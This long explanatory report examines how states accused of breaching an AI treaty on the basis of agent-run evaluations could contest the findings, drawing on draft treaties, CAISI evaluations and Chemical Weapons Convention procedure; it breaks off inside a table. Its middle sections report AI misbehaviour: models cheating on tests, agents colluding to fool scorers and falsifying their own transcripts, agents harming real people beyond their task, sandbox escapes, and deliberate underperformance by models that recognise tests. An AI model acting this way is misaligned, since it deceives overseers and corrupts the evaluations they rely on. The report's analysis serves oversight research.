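# Due-process rights of accused states to contest automated AI compliance findings

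## What is an automated AI compliance finding, and what would due process mean for a state?

An automated AI compliance finding is a statement by an international body, based on tests run by AI agents, that a country has or has not kept its promises about artificial intelligence. An AI agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, without a person directing each step. As of December 2026, no international body appears to have the power to make these findings, but researchers have drafted treaties that would create a body that could. Some governments already test foreign models and publish the results.

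Arms control has a long history of states disputing inspectors' accusations. Much of it concerns physical evidence, such as a soil sample that a second laboratory can reanalyse. A model's test score is less solid evidence, because it depends on which tasks the testers chose, how long the model had to work on them and what counted as success. A state that thinks the score is wrong will want to examine all of these, but the inspecting body may have good reasons to keep some of them secret.

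### One finding, from treaty limit to decision

Suppose a group of states signs a treaty that bans each party from building a model that solves more than 50% of a defined class of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into simulated computer networks. The treaty sets up an international inspectorate to check compliance. State A declares a new model and gives the inspectorate access to it.

The inspectorate cannot spare enough experts to test every declared model by hand, so it uses an agent-run evaluation, a test in which other AI agents choose, run or score the tasks. One agent draws 200 tasks from a larger bank. Another feeds them to State A's model through a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and records what it does. The model works on each task until it finishes or uses up its budget. A grader then decides whether the attempt counts as a success. The grader may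 be a program that looks for a particular file on the target machine, another AI model that reads the record of the attempt, or a person.

This produces a test design and raw outputs. The test design consists of the tasks, instructions, tools, scoring rules and pass mark. The raw outputs are the complete, unsummarised record of what the tested model and the testing agents did.

The grader counts 116 successes out of 200, or 58%. An agent drafts a report, a human inspector reads and signs it, and the inspectorate sends it to State A as a preliminary finding, which the accused state may comment on before it becomes final. State A denies the breach. If the inspectorate does not change its conclusion, it issues its compliance finding, and a council of member states decides what to do about it.

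The treaty bars scores above 50%, so 100 successes would be lawful. If 16 of the 116 successes should not have counted, and nothing else changes, there is no breach. Graders and testing agents do make errors that could produce a gap of that size. But State A cannot identify 16 wrongly counted successes from the 58% score alone. It needs to know which tasks the model supposedly solved, and how. The inspectorate worries that State A may be lying. Any procedure has to work whether the finding is wrong or State A is lying, since nobody outside State A knows at this stage which is true.

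A human inspector who reads and signs a ten-page report has checked the report, but the signature alone does not show whether the inspector checked any of the 200 attempts.

### How things stand in December 2026

Diplomacy has not come close to such a treaty. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). (The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue had begun, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two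 sides reached an understanding later that month that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither explained how this would work. None of these reported commitments limits what a model may do or appoints anyone to test it.

National law offers an inspectorate little to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI models, spread over sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the European Union's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework act, oblige the model's developer to do something. Most often the developer evaluates itself. After that count, in 2026, the European Union adopted rules on contesting model evaluations, but they protect AI developers, not states.

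Proposals for international agreements are more common, and most concern hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Six include challenge inspections (on-demand visits to a suspected site), and three include rerunning computing work that a developer has declared. The comparison covers only technical feasibility and sets aside legal and sovereignty questions. That scope is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but it means the comparison does not address what an accused state may demand.

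The draft treaty on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes closest to State A's situation. Under Article XIII, an international agency, the ISIA, could require tests of models that states had trained within the treaty's limits. ISIA officials would conduct the tests at the agency's facilities or at monitored computing sites, using methods the agency chooses. Other governments "may be informed" which tests took place, and the agency "may provide" a summary of the results. These provisions permit the agency to share information but give states no right to receive it. The Director-General could release detailed information on the ground that doing so may reduce the chance of human extinction, but that ground does not help a state defend itself.

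These tests also have a different purpose from the ones in State A's case. They help the agency decide whether the treaty's thresholds need revising, and a high score would not by itself put any state in breach. A high score could still lead to an accusation, because *Article X* of the same draft lets the agency conduct a challenge inspection on "credible information about dangerous AI activities", and an alarming test result might well qualify. A majority of the Executive Council, the treaty's governing committee, would have to approve the inspection. The host state would then have 24 hours to grant access, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No state would face more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection would have to approve the inspectors,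 but the draft gives the inspected state no comparable say over how anyone tests its models.

Disputes would go to the Executive Council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets out a similar scheme in more detail. A state raises its concern with the state it suspects and shares it with the Director-General and the Council. If the two states cannot resolve it, the Council may have a technical body compile further documentation, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the Council finds a violation, it can reprimand the state or take steps to prevent dangerous activity. Both drafts borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the commentary in *Article XI Dispute Resolution* adds that the Council could pass its recommendations to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council.

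*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* proposes a different system, in which a new organisation would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, with on-site inspections as a backstop. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, researchers associated with Uppsala University, developed the proposal after a research sprint on arms control and AI in April 2026. They drew on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Unusual computing activity would trigger a challenge automatically, so no state would have to accuse another. The researchers favour this because states have tended not to call for a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspected violator.

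The reason is a good one, but an automatic trigger changes the position of the accused state. In the Chemical Weapons Convention model, another government has put its name to a suspicion and can be pressed to justify it. With an automatic trigger, the accused state faces only the inspectorate and its instruments, and can learn about the case against it only from them.

The same group points out that any treaty limit on what models can do would be difficult to inspect, because inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Chemical inspectors check whether a substance is present, and some older inspection procedures never had to support the kind of judgement AI would require. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests a multilateral body that would certify compliance through checks built into chips and conduct audits when someone contests the result. That would help with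 hardware, but checks built into chips could not establish that 116 attempts at breaking into a network succeeded.

### The nearest existing practice

Governments publish test results about other countries' models. The main example is a September 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, that model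 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. The US Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, introduced the results as a comparison of American and "adversary AI".

CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in November 2025. NIST reported that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after that model's release in June. In July, it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute.

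NIST's published accounts of the two DeepSeek evaluations and the Kimi K3 assessment mention no formal chance for the developer or the Chinese government to reply, though there may have been informal contact. CAISI was not accusing anyone of breaking a treaty, so it had less reason to offer a hearing than an inspectorate would. Still, the evaluations show what an accused state would have to argue about.

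DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case, because the developer and the evaluator disagree. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about level with American models released two months earlier, while NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts it about eight months behind. CAISI's benchmarks included held-out tests, which are kept secret so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also makes them hard for the developer to check. CAISI took some steps that would matter to State A. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so that it could not pick them by their results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. It also disclosed that its scores on one well-known software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, and attributed this to differences in instructions, supporting software and computing budget. A difference of that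 sort could decide whether a model is found to exceed a treaty limit.

The scoring rule could also change the finding. In the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, the model had to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If a treaty set a 50% limit on this test, the same ten attempts would put the model in breach when scored by average progress (53%), but well under the limit when scored by completed attacks (10%). If the treaty limits what a model "solves" without defining the term, whoever writes the scoring rule decides whether there is a breach.

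None of this is quite an agent-run evaluation, because CAISI ran the tested models as agents but NIST describes its human experts as the evaluators. CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, is also not a neutral body. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate includes assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards. A national agency can have such a mandate, but an inspectorate with one would not convince any state it accused. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, and history suggests that states see the value of this. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found that institutional bodies conducted 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the same Uppsala data, although they account for only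 21% of all the mechanisms.

A separate dispute shows how states contest technical accusations when no procedure exists. American officials have accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. China's Ministry of Commerce answered the accusation about Kimi K3 with a press statement, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a flat rejection. When a US advisory later named six firms and attributed particular models to each, China rejected that too, without addressing the particulars, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. China may have had no good answer, but it also had no forum where one would have helped its case.

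### What due process means

Due process is the idea that an authority must follow a fair procedure before it takes something from someone. The phrase comes from English law. *Process Failure* (Polanco and Stacy, 2024) traces the idea to Magna Carta and then to the US Constitution, under which the government may not deprive a person of life, liberty or property without due process. A fair procedure is harder to define. The best-known attempt is a list of ten elements of a fair hearing, which the American judge Henry Friendly set out in a 1975 article. The left column below follows Polanco and Stacy's summary of that list. The right column is an extrapolation to State A, and no existing treaty contains it.

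| Friendly's element | What it could mean for State A |
|---|---|
| An unbiased tribunal | People who did not design or run the tests rule on its objections |
| Notice of the action and its grounds | A preliminary finding that names the rule, the model and the score |
| A chance to argue against the action | Time to answer before the finding becomes final |
| A right to present evidence and call witnesses | Its own test results, and testimony from its engineers |
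| A right to see the other side's evidence | The test design and the raw outputs |
| Cross-examination of opposing witnesses | Questions to the inspector who signed |
| A decision based only on the evidence presented | No reliance on intelligence reports that it never saw |
| Representation by counsel | Lawyers and technical experts of its own choice |
| A record of the evidence | Complete logs of all 200 attempts |
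| Written findings and reasons | An account of why 116 attempts counted as successes |

Some of these carry over more easily than others. Cross-examination assumes a witness who saw something. In State A's case, programs rather than people observed most of the 200 attempts, and the inspector who signed may know little more about a given attempt than State A does.

As Polanco and Stacy stress, nobody expects every American proceeding to include every element on Friendly's list. A state university that expels a student owes far less process than a criminal court. To decide how much process is due, American courts use a balancing test from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that the government owed him a hearing before it stopped paying. The Court weighed three things: the private interest at stake; the risk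 of error under the existing procedure and the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Eldridge lost, but the agency's existing procedure already included a tentative assessment with reasons, a summary of the evidence, access to the file and a chance to respond, all before the payments stopped. Article XIII of the draft treaty would give a state no right to any of these.

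The same test can apply to State A, with the other treaty parties in the government's place. State A's interest is large even if no sanctions follow. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes, as its pessimistic case, that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, publishing the finding imposes most of the penalty, and a correction six months later repairs only part of the damage. This is a reason to let State A respond before publication.

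How well a safeguard protects against error depends on whether it could uncover sixteen mistaken successes. Access to the raw outputs plausibly could, but oral argument about the treaty's object and purpose could do so only if the dispute is about which tasks belong to the dangerous class.

The interests weighing against more procedure are stronger here than in *Mathews*, where the government was largely concerned with money and administration. If State A really has built a dangerous model, every week of procedure is a week in which the model exists and may be in use. And if State A receives all 200 tasks, the inspectorate can no longer rely on them to test State A's next model. The balancing test does not determine how these considerations come out, but it does require each safeguard to be justified separately, so State A may be entitled to some due-process safeguards and not others.

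### Where a state's procedural rights come from

Friendly and the *Mathews* Court were writing about persons, so a state cannot simply rely on what they said. The Fifth Amendment protects any "person", and in 2002 a US federal appeals court held in *Price v. Libya* that a foreign state is not one. Human rights treaties do not help either, since the fair-trial guarantees in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protect individuals, and states must provide them.

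A state's procedural rights have other sources. The most important is the text of the treaty, because states bind themselves by consent and can write in whatever rights of notice, access and reply they can negotiate. Another is the equality of the parties, which the International Court of Justice called the basic principle for the Court in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. A third is the general principles of law, which the Court's Statute lists among the sources the Court applies. The principles usually proposed are the right to be heard and the rule that nobody may judge their own case. Polanco and Stacy observe that the fundamental features of due process are recognisable worldwide, but they warn against copying American requirements into an international system with a different purpose.

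These last two sources are seriously limited because they have developed mainly around courts and tribunals, and an inspectorate is neither. An inspectorate that withholds its raw outputs can say that it is collecting facts, not judging anyone. If the treaty doesn't cover access to those outputs, State A's legal claim to them would be weak, however good its moral claim. A state that wants these rights should therefore ask for them during treaty negotiations, before it knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused.

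Polanco and Stacy suggest part of the reason other parties would agree to due process for an accused state. Due process protects the individual party, but it also gives the whole system legitimacy, because people are more likely to accept a system they live under if they think they have a voice in it. Unlike most individuals, states can leave. Finke expects an agreement on AI to let states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances and recommends a notice period of four months. A great power might well withdraw if it believed it had been condemned based on a secret test.

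### Is a compliance finding a political judgement?

One might reply that a finding that State A is in breach is a political judgement by other governments about whether they can still trust it. Governments often make such judgements on incomplete and secret evidence, and owe nobody a hearing first. The draft treaties give this view some support, because they have a council of states, not a court, determine violations. Scher and colleagues also accept that no agreement can stop a state from taking the protective measures it thinks its security requires. A practical argument is that trial-like procedure takes time, and a state that is cheating would have a strong incentive to use all the time available.

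The view is right about the last step of State A's case. How to respond to a breach is a political question, and a council may reasonably act on suspicion when the danger is great and the measure is easy to reverse. The view is much less convincing about the earlier steps. "The model solved 116 of 200 tasks" is a factual claim. It is true or false whatever the council thinks of State A, and the council will rely on it because it seems to be more than one government's opinion of another. The need for speed also doesn't rule out every safeguard. Handing over a log file takes an afternoon, and the council can order State A to suspend use of the model while State A's engineers read the file.

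## How can tests run by AI agents accuse a compliant state?

State A's treaty sets a ceiling on what a model may do, so errors that raise the model's score can make a compliant state look like a violator, while errors that lower it can help a violator escape. If a treaty instead set a floor, for example by requiring models to refuse 95% of requests for help with a cyberattack, these effects would be reversed. Both kinds of error are common, and some of the best-documented ones would not have harmed State A.

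### Wrong answer keys

Experts sometimes write wrong answer keys, even for problems in their own field. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every case. Two other problems left a convention unspecified, so an agent could reach a different answer without making a mistake.

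The problem may be worse elsewhere. The LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* is about likely errors in the answer key of a well-known test of expert knowledge.

Errors in an answer key usually lower a good model's score. An error raises the score only if the model makes the same mistake, which is unlikely when the answer is a long number but much more likely on a multiple-choice test or when the key was in the model's training data.

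### Graders that fail good answers or pass bad ones

Many tests have no answer key in this sense. Instead, a program runs the model's work and checks whether it behaves correctly, and that program can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, 93 software developers screened the tasks, with three looking at each one. Even after this screening, Epoch AI estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

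The developer's own audit was harsher. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, at least 59.4% had checks that rejected working solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI had encouraged people to switch to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but then audited that too, as *Separating signal from noise* explains. It found flaws in 30% of the tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. Since the best pass rate on the same 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, roughly a tenth of the tasks must have been both flawed and passed. Some of those passes may have been deserved, because a flawed task can still accept a correct solution.

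OpenAI's first audit and the physicists' corrections both started from answers that graders had marked wrong. That method works well for finding graders that are too strict but poorly for finding lenient ones. State A needs an audit that starts from the 116 successes instead. A fair inspectorate would recheck the 84 failures too, so an objection could raise State A's score.

AI models can also do the grading, but their accuracy depends heavily on the task. Chandra and colleagues regarded AI judges as an extra source of error, so they rewrote their problems to let a program compare numbers instead. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a more favourable result. An AI reviewer read 172 programs that cheated on a coding task and approved only one. But the reviewer faced only one known kind of cheat, and a reviewer that rejected every program would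 have scored even better on this test. An error rate applies only to the grader and tasks it was measured on. Before relying on an AI grader, an inspectorate would have to let experts regrade a sample of its decisions, including both successes and failures.

### How much grader error would clear State A?

The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose State A's model truly solves 50% of the tasks, exactly the legal limit, and the grader passes 16% of wrong answers. Of 200 attempts, 100 succeed and 100 fail, but the grader passes 16 of the failures. The model is therefore credited with 116 successes, or 58%, which is the score in State A's preliminary finding.

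The grader may also fail some correct answers, and those mistakes pull the other way. If *p* is the true success rate, *f* the share of wrong answers that the grader passes and *m* the share of correct answers that it fails, then

reported score = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Solving for *p* gives the true score behind a reported 58%:

| Wrong answers passed (*f*) | Correct answers failed (*m*) | True score (*p*) |
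|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 58% |
| 5% | 0% | 56% |
| 16% | 0% | 50% |
| 16% | 10% | 57% |
| 26% | 10% | 50% |

So it is not enough for State A to show that the grader was sloppy. A grader that passes 16% of wrong answers clears State A if it never fails a correct one, but leaves it well over the limit if it also fails 10% of correct ones. (All of this ignores chance variation between runs, which can also move a score across the line.)

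Lenient grading inflates the scores of weak models most, because they fail more often and give the grader more failures to pass by mistake. With *f* at 16%, a model that truly solves 5% of the tasks appears to solve 20%. That is still well under a limit of 50%, but a cautious treaty might well set the limit at 10% for the most dangerous tasks, and the state would then be wrongly found in breach.

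### Successes that do not show the banned ability

A model can also pass a task without doing what the task was meant to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this cheating when the model goes outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. In the cyber tests, the models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Some instead searched the internet for the solution or probed the testing software for leaks of the answer. AISI reviews the records of its published capability tests by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

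The way evaluators count cheating can change a model's score more than twentyfold. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, as they do under METR's usual method, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Under a treaty that capped the time horizon at 100 hours, the same data could put the model well under the limit or far over it. Even the lower estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

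Under a treaty on hacking, some kinds of cheating on a test could reasonably count as evidence, although State A would argue that none should. A model that looks up the solution online has shown only that it can use a search engine. But if a model breaks into the computer running the test, it has done some hacking, possibly harder than the task required, and an inspectorate could reasonably treat that as evidence of the banned ability. The break-in does not show that the model solved the task, so a treaty that counts solved tasks needs a separate rule for break-ins.

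AISI once set up a cyber task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve, and the model under test tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. Any recorded success on an impossible task must be an error, so an inspectorate could mix a few such tasks in with the others to estimate how often cheating or lenient grading produces a false success.

### A different configuration from the declared one

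The harness, the tools and the computing budget all affect what a model achieves. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, models' scores rose significantly. (Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, so a token limit caps how much work it can do.)

But more tools do not always mean a higher score. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once with web access and once without. Astra solved 49 of 50 problems with the web and 46 without it. The agent built on GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, solved 21 (42%) with the web and 26 (52%) without it, so a 50% ceiling would fall between its two results. The researchers trace most of GLM's gap to a group of linked problems, where the agent with web access made a sign error early on and carried it through. The finding could therefore have depended on the choice of configuration,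 or on a single error that affected several linked problems.

Safeguards also matter. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI research, describes a test of whether models could break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. AISI used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its protections switched off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts the model carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm. That figure excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to take part. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rate to about 16%.

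Neither number is wrong. The 45% is the relevant figure if the treaty limits what a model *can* do, and the 16% is relevant if it limits what the model *will* do. The choice of harness also depends on what the treaty limits. State A may object that it never runs its model with such good tools, and the inspectorate may answer that a thief or a later government would. Testing an unfamiliar configuration is an error only if the treaty, or a declaration that the inspectorate accepted, specifies a different one.

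### Agents that break instructions or misreport

The people in charge could have made most of the mistakes described so far without AI agents. Using agents adds the possibility that the record itself is false.

The most serious known case comes from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They cooperated on ways to fool the automated scorer, and some worked out how to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents,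 which they described as often unreliable.

These were the agents being tested, and an inspectorate would be in a similar position. If a model fakes a success, that result becomes evidence against the state that built it, though the state may have had no part in the deception and may not know about it.

AISI, an official evaluator, reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before resuming them, it tightened controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

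Vaid's experiments offer the best clue to how agents that run tests might behave, though the agents in them were programming rather than inspecting. He gave agents coding problems in which one of the automated checks was faulty, so that correct code would fail it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty check, but 7% of agents working alone did it. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

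Even after the AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat cheated themselves. In 256-agent networks without accept or reject labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Suppose that the inspectorate's agents must confirm that each task works before giving it to State A's model. One agent approves a broken task, and the others see this in a shared log. If they behave like Vaid's programmers, many will approve broken tasks too. The inspectorate therefore can't assume that errors on the 200 tasks are independent and will roughly average out. All 16 of State A's disputed successes could stem from that one bad example.

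This argument has limits. Most of Vaid's experiments used one OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it had an accepted cheat in view. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem than those that had started with an empty record (70% against 32%), but most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes (39% against 32%). An inspectorate would probably avoid much of the problem if it chose its testing agents carefully and kept them from reading each other's work, and State A would want to know whether it had done so.

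### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested and changes its behaviour as a result. According to 凤凰网科技's account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one set of pre-release tests. That figure does not measure how often the model believed it was being tested or acted differently, but a model that considers the possibility this often could change its behaviour in nearly every test.

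Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests could look harmless under evaluation and behave differently in use. If compliance means scoring below a limit, such a model could deliberately fail dangerous tasks. This would mainly hide violations, so it is mostly a problem for the accuser. But it also gives the inspectorate a legitimate reason to keep its tasks secret, because a model can more easily recognise a test that its developer has studied.

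If everyone knows that models can hide their abilities, a low score is no longer enough to clear a state. A compliant state whose model really is weak may face the suspicion that the model is deliberately underperforming, and it is very hard to prove that a model could not have done better.

### How many accusations would be false?

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false accusations if violations are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an inspectorate carries out 1,000 evaluations and 20 of them (2%) involve a real violation. It detects 90% of these, making 18 true accusations. It also raises a false alarm in 3% of the 980 evaluations where the state has complied, making about 29 false ones. Roughly six in ten of the 47 accusations are therefore wrong, even though any one compliant state had a 97% chance of passing.

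If models that recognise the test hide half of the violations the inspectorate would otherwise have caught, true accusations fall to 9 while false ones stay at 29, so more than three-quarters of the accused states are innocent. Evaluation awareness therefore makes an accusation less reliable even though it adds no false alarms.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that 2% of evaluations involve real violations, a rate nobody would know in practice. If the rate were 20%, with the original detection rate, there would be 180 true accusations and 24 false ones. An inspectorate that tests only models it already suspects, on good evidence, is closer to that case than one that routinely tests every declared model. The risk of a false alarm would also vary among compliant states. A state whose model solves 49% of the tasks is far more likely to be falsely accused than one whose model solves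 5%, so neither State A nor the inspectorate can simply quote an average error rate to support its case.

### What State A can see from outside

State A has the model, so it can run it on public benchmarks and check whether the inspectorate's score is out of line with the results. If the report describes the harness, the tools and the budget, State A can compare them with its own declaration. If the report gives separate counts for refusals and suspected cheats, State A can recalculate the score under another rule. It can make the base-rate argument without any access, but that argument only shows that accusations in general may be unreliable, and a council will want to know whether this particular accusation is.

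The other errors are harder for State A to find. OpenAI could examine the tasks behind its benchmark scores, and the physicists could ask the people who wrote their answer keys. State A can do neither when the tests are held out, so it cannot find a wrong key unless someone shows it the task and the key. To find a cheat, or an answer that the grader wrongly passed, it needs the record of the attempt. If the testing agents were at fault, it needs the record of what those agents did, including what they read from one another, in a copy that no agent could have edited.

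When the problem is evaluation awareness, the inspectorate is the party that lacks access. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need to look inside a model, not just at its answers, to deal with this problem, and here only State A can allow them to do so.

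## What can a state demand in a chemical weapons challenge inspection?

The draft AI treaties borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Under that treaty, an accused state can demand to see the accusation in writing, watch everything the inspectors do, and receive copies of the data they gather about its site and a portion of every sample. It has much less say over what the inspectors conclude. No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, so these rights have not been tested in one. But Syria and Russia have long disputed chemical weapons evidence that investigators gathered by other means.

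### From the accusation to the inspection plan

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection of any place under the other state's control. The article encourages the accuser to ask questions first. The suspected state then has ten days to answer and must explain how its answer resolves the doubt. It can also ask the treaty's Executive Council to help clear up doubts about itself. But the accuser may request an inspection without going through any of these steps first.

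*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, sets out the detailed steps. The accuser sends its request to the Council and the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. The request must identify the provisions at issue, describe the suspected breach and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The Director-General passes it to the accused state, with the location of the site, at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. The accused state can therefore read the case against it before the inspection starts, but that case may be incomplete, because "appropriate" arguably allows the accuser to withhold secret intelligence.

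Neither the accused state nor its accuser can vote on whether the inspection goes ahead. It proceeds unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all Council members (31 of 41) vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares's draft AI treaty reverses this default by requiring a majority vote for an inspection to proceed. That protects an innocent state from harassment, but it also helps a guilty state with powerful allies. The chemical treaty deals with harassment mainly afterwards, when the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right and, if so, considers making it pay some of the costs.

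The accused state has some control over the inspectors and their equipment. No national of the accused or accusing state may join the team. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, Part II of the same annex, also apply to challenge inspections except where Part X differs. They let a state reject individual inspectors, but only before it receives notice of an inspection. The state may also check the team's equipment on arrival and refuse anything that does not match the approved type. Both rules would suit an agent-run evaluation. State A could check that the harness and the grader are the approved versions, and it could object to testing agents built on a model from the accuser's own companies.

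After a briefing at the site, the team writes an inspection plan that sets out its activities and the areas it wants to enter, and shows it to the accused state. The state can propose changes at any stage, and the team must consider them. This right exists to protect sensitive equipment, information and areas unrelated to chemical weapons. It does not let the state argue that the inspectors' method is unsound. State A's complaint would probably be about method, such as the scoring rule or the choice of tasks, so it would need a broader right.

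### Managed access

Under managed access, the accused state must let the inspectors into the site but negotiates with them over what they see. Under Part X, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or have the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals, so that a laboratory does not learn the recipe for an unrelated product.

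In return, the state must allow as much access as it can, and it may not use national security to conceal a breach. Whenever it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The team assesses the state's cooperation in its report, so shielding too much may count against it.

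State A could strike the same bargain by refusing to hand over its model but letting the inspectorate test it on State A's own computers, provided that State A also helped the inspectors confirm that this was the declared model. Much as chemical analysis can be restricted, the inspectorate could agree to test only the banned class of tasks and learn nothing about how good the model is at designing drugs. Asking to log off the computers would be less reasonable than at a chemical plant, where they are usually incidental to the suspicion, because they are what an AI inspection has to examine.

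An AI inspectorate would also have good reason to insist on faster access than chemical weapons inspectors get. In a chemical weapons challenge inspection, the accused state can dispute the boundary of the site and keep inspectors outside for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Meanwhile, the inspectors can monitor the exits and inspect departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars. The inspection may then last no more than 84 hours unless the accused state agrees to extend it. Traces of a chemical may survive a hurried clean-up, but one person could carry a copy of a model out on a few drives and leave a weaker version behind.

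### The report and the right to reply

The official treaty text, published as the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, sets a timetable for what follows.

| Deadline | What the accused state receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after the inspection ends | Written preliminary findings, a list of samples and copies of the data leaving the site | Discuss them with the team and clear up ambiguities |
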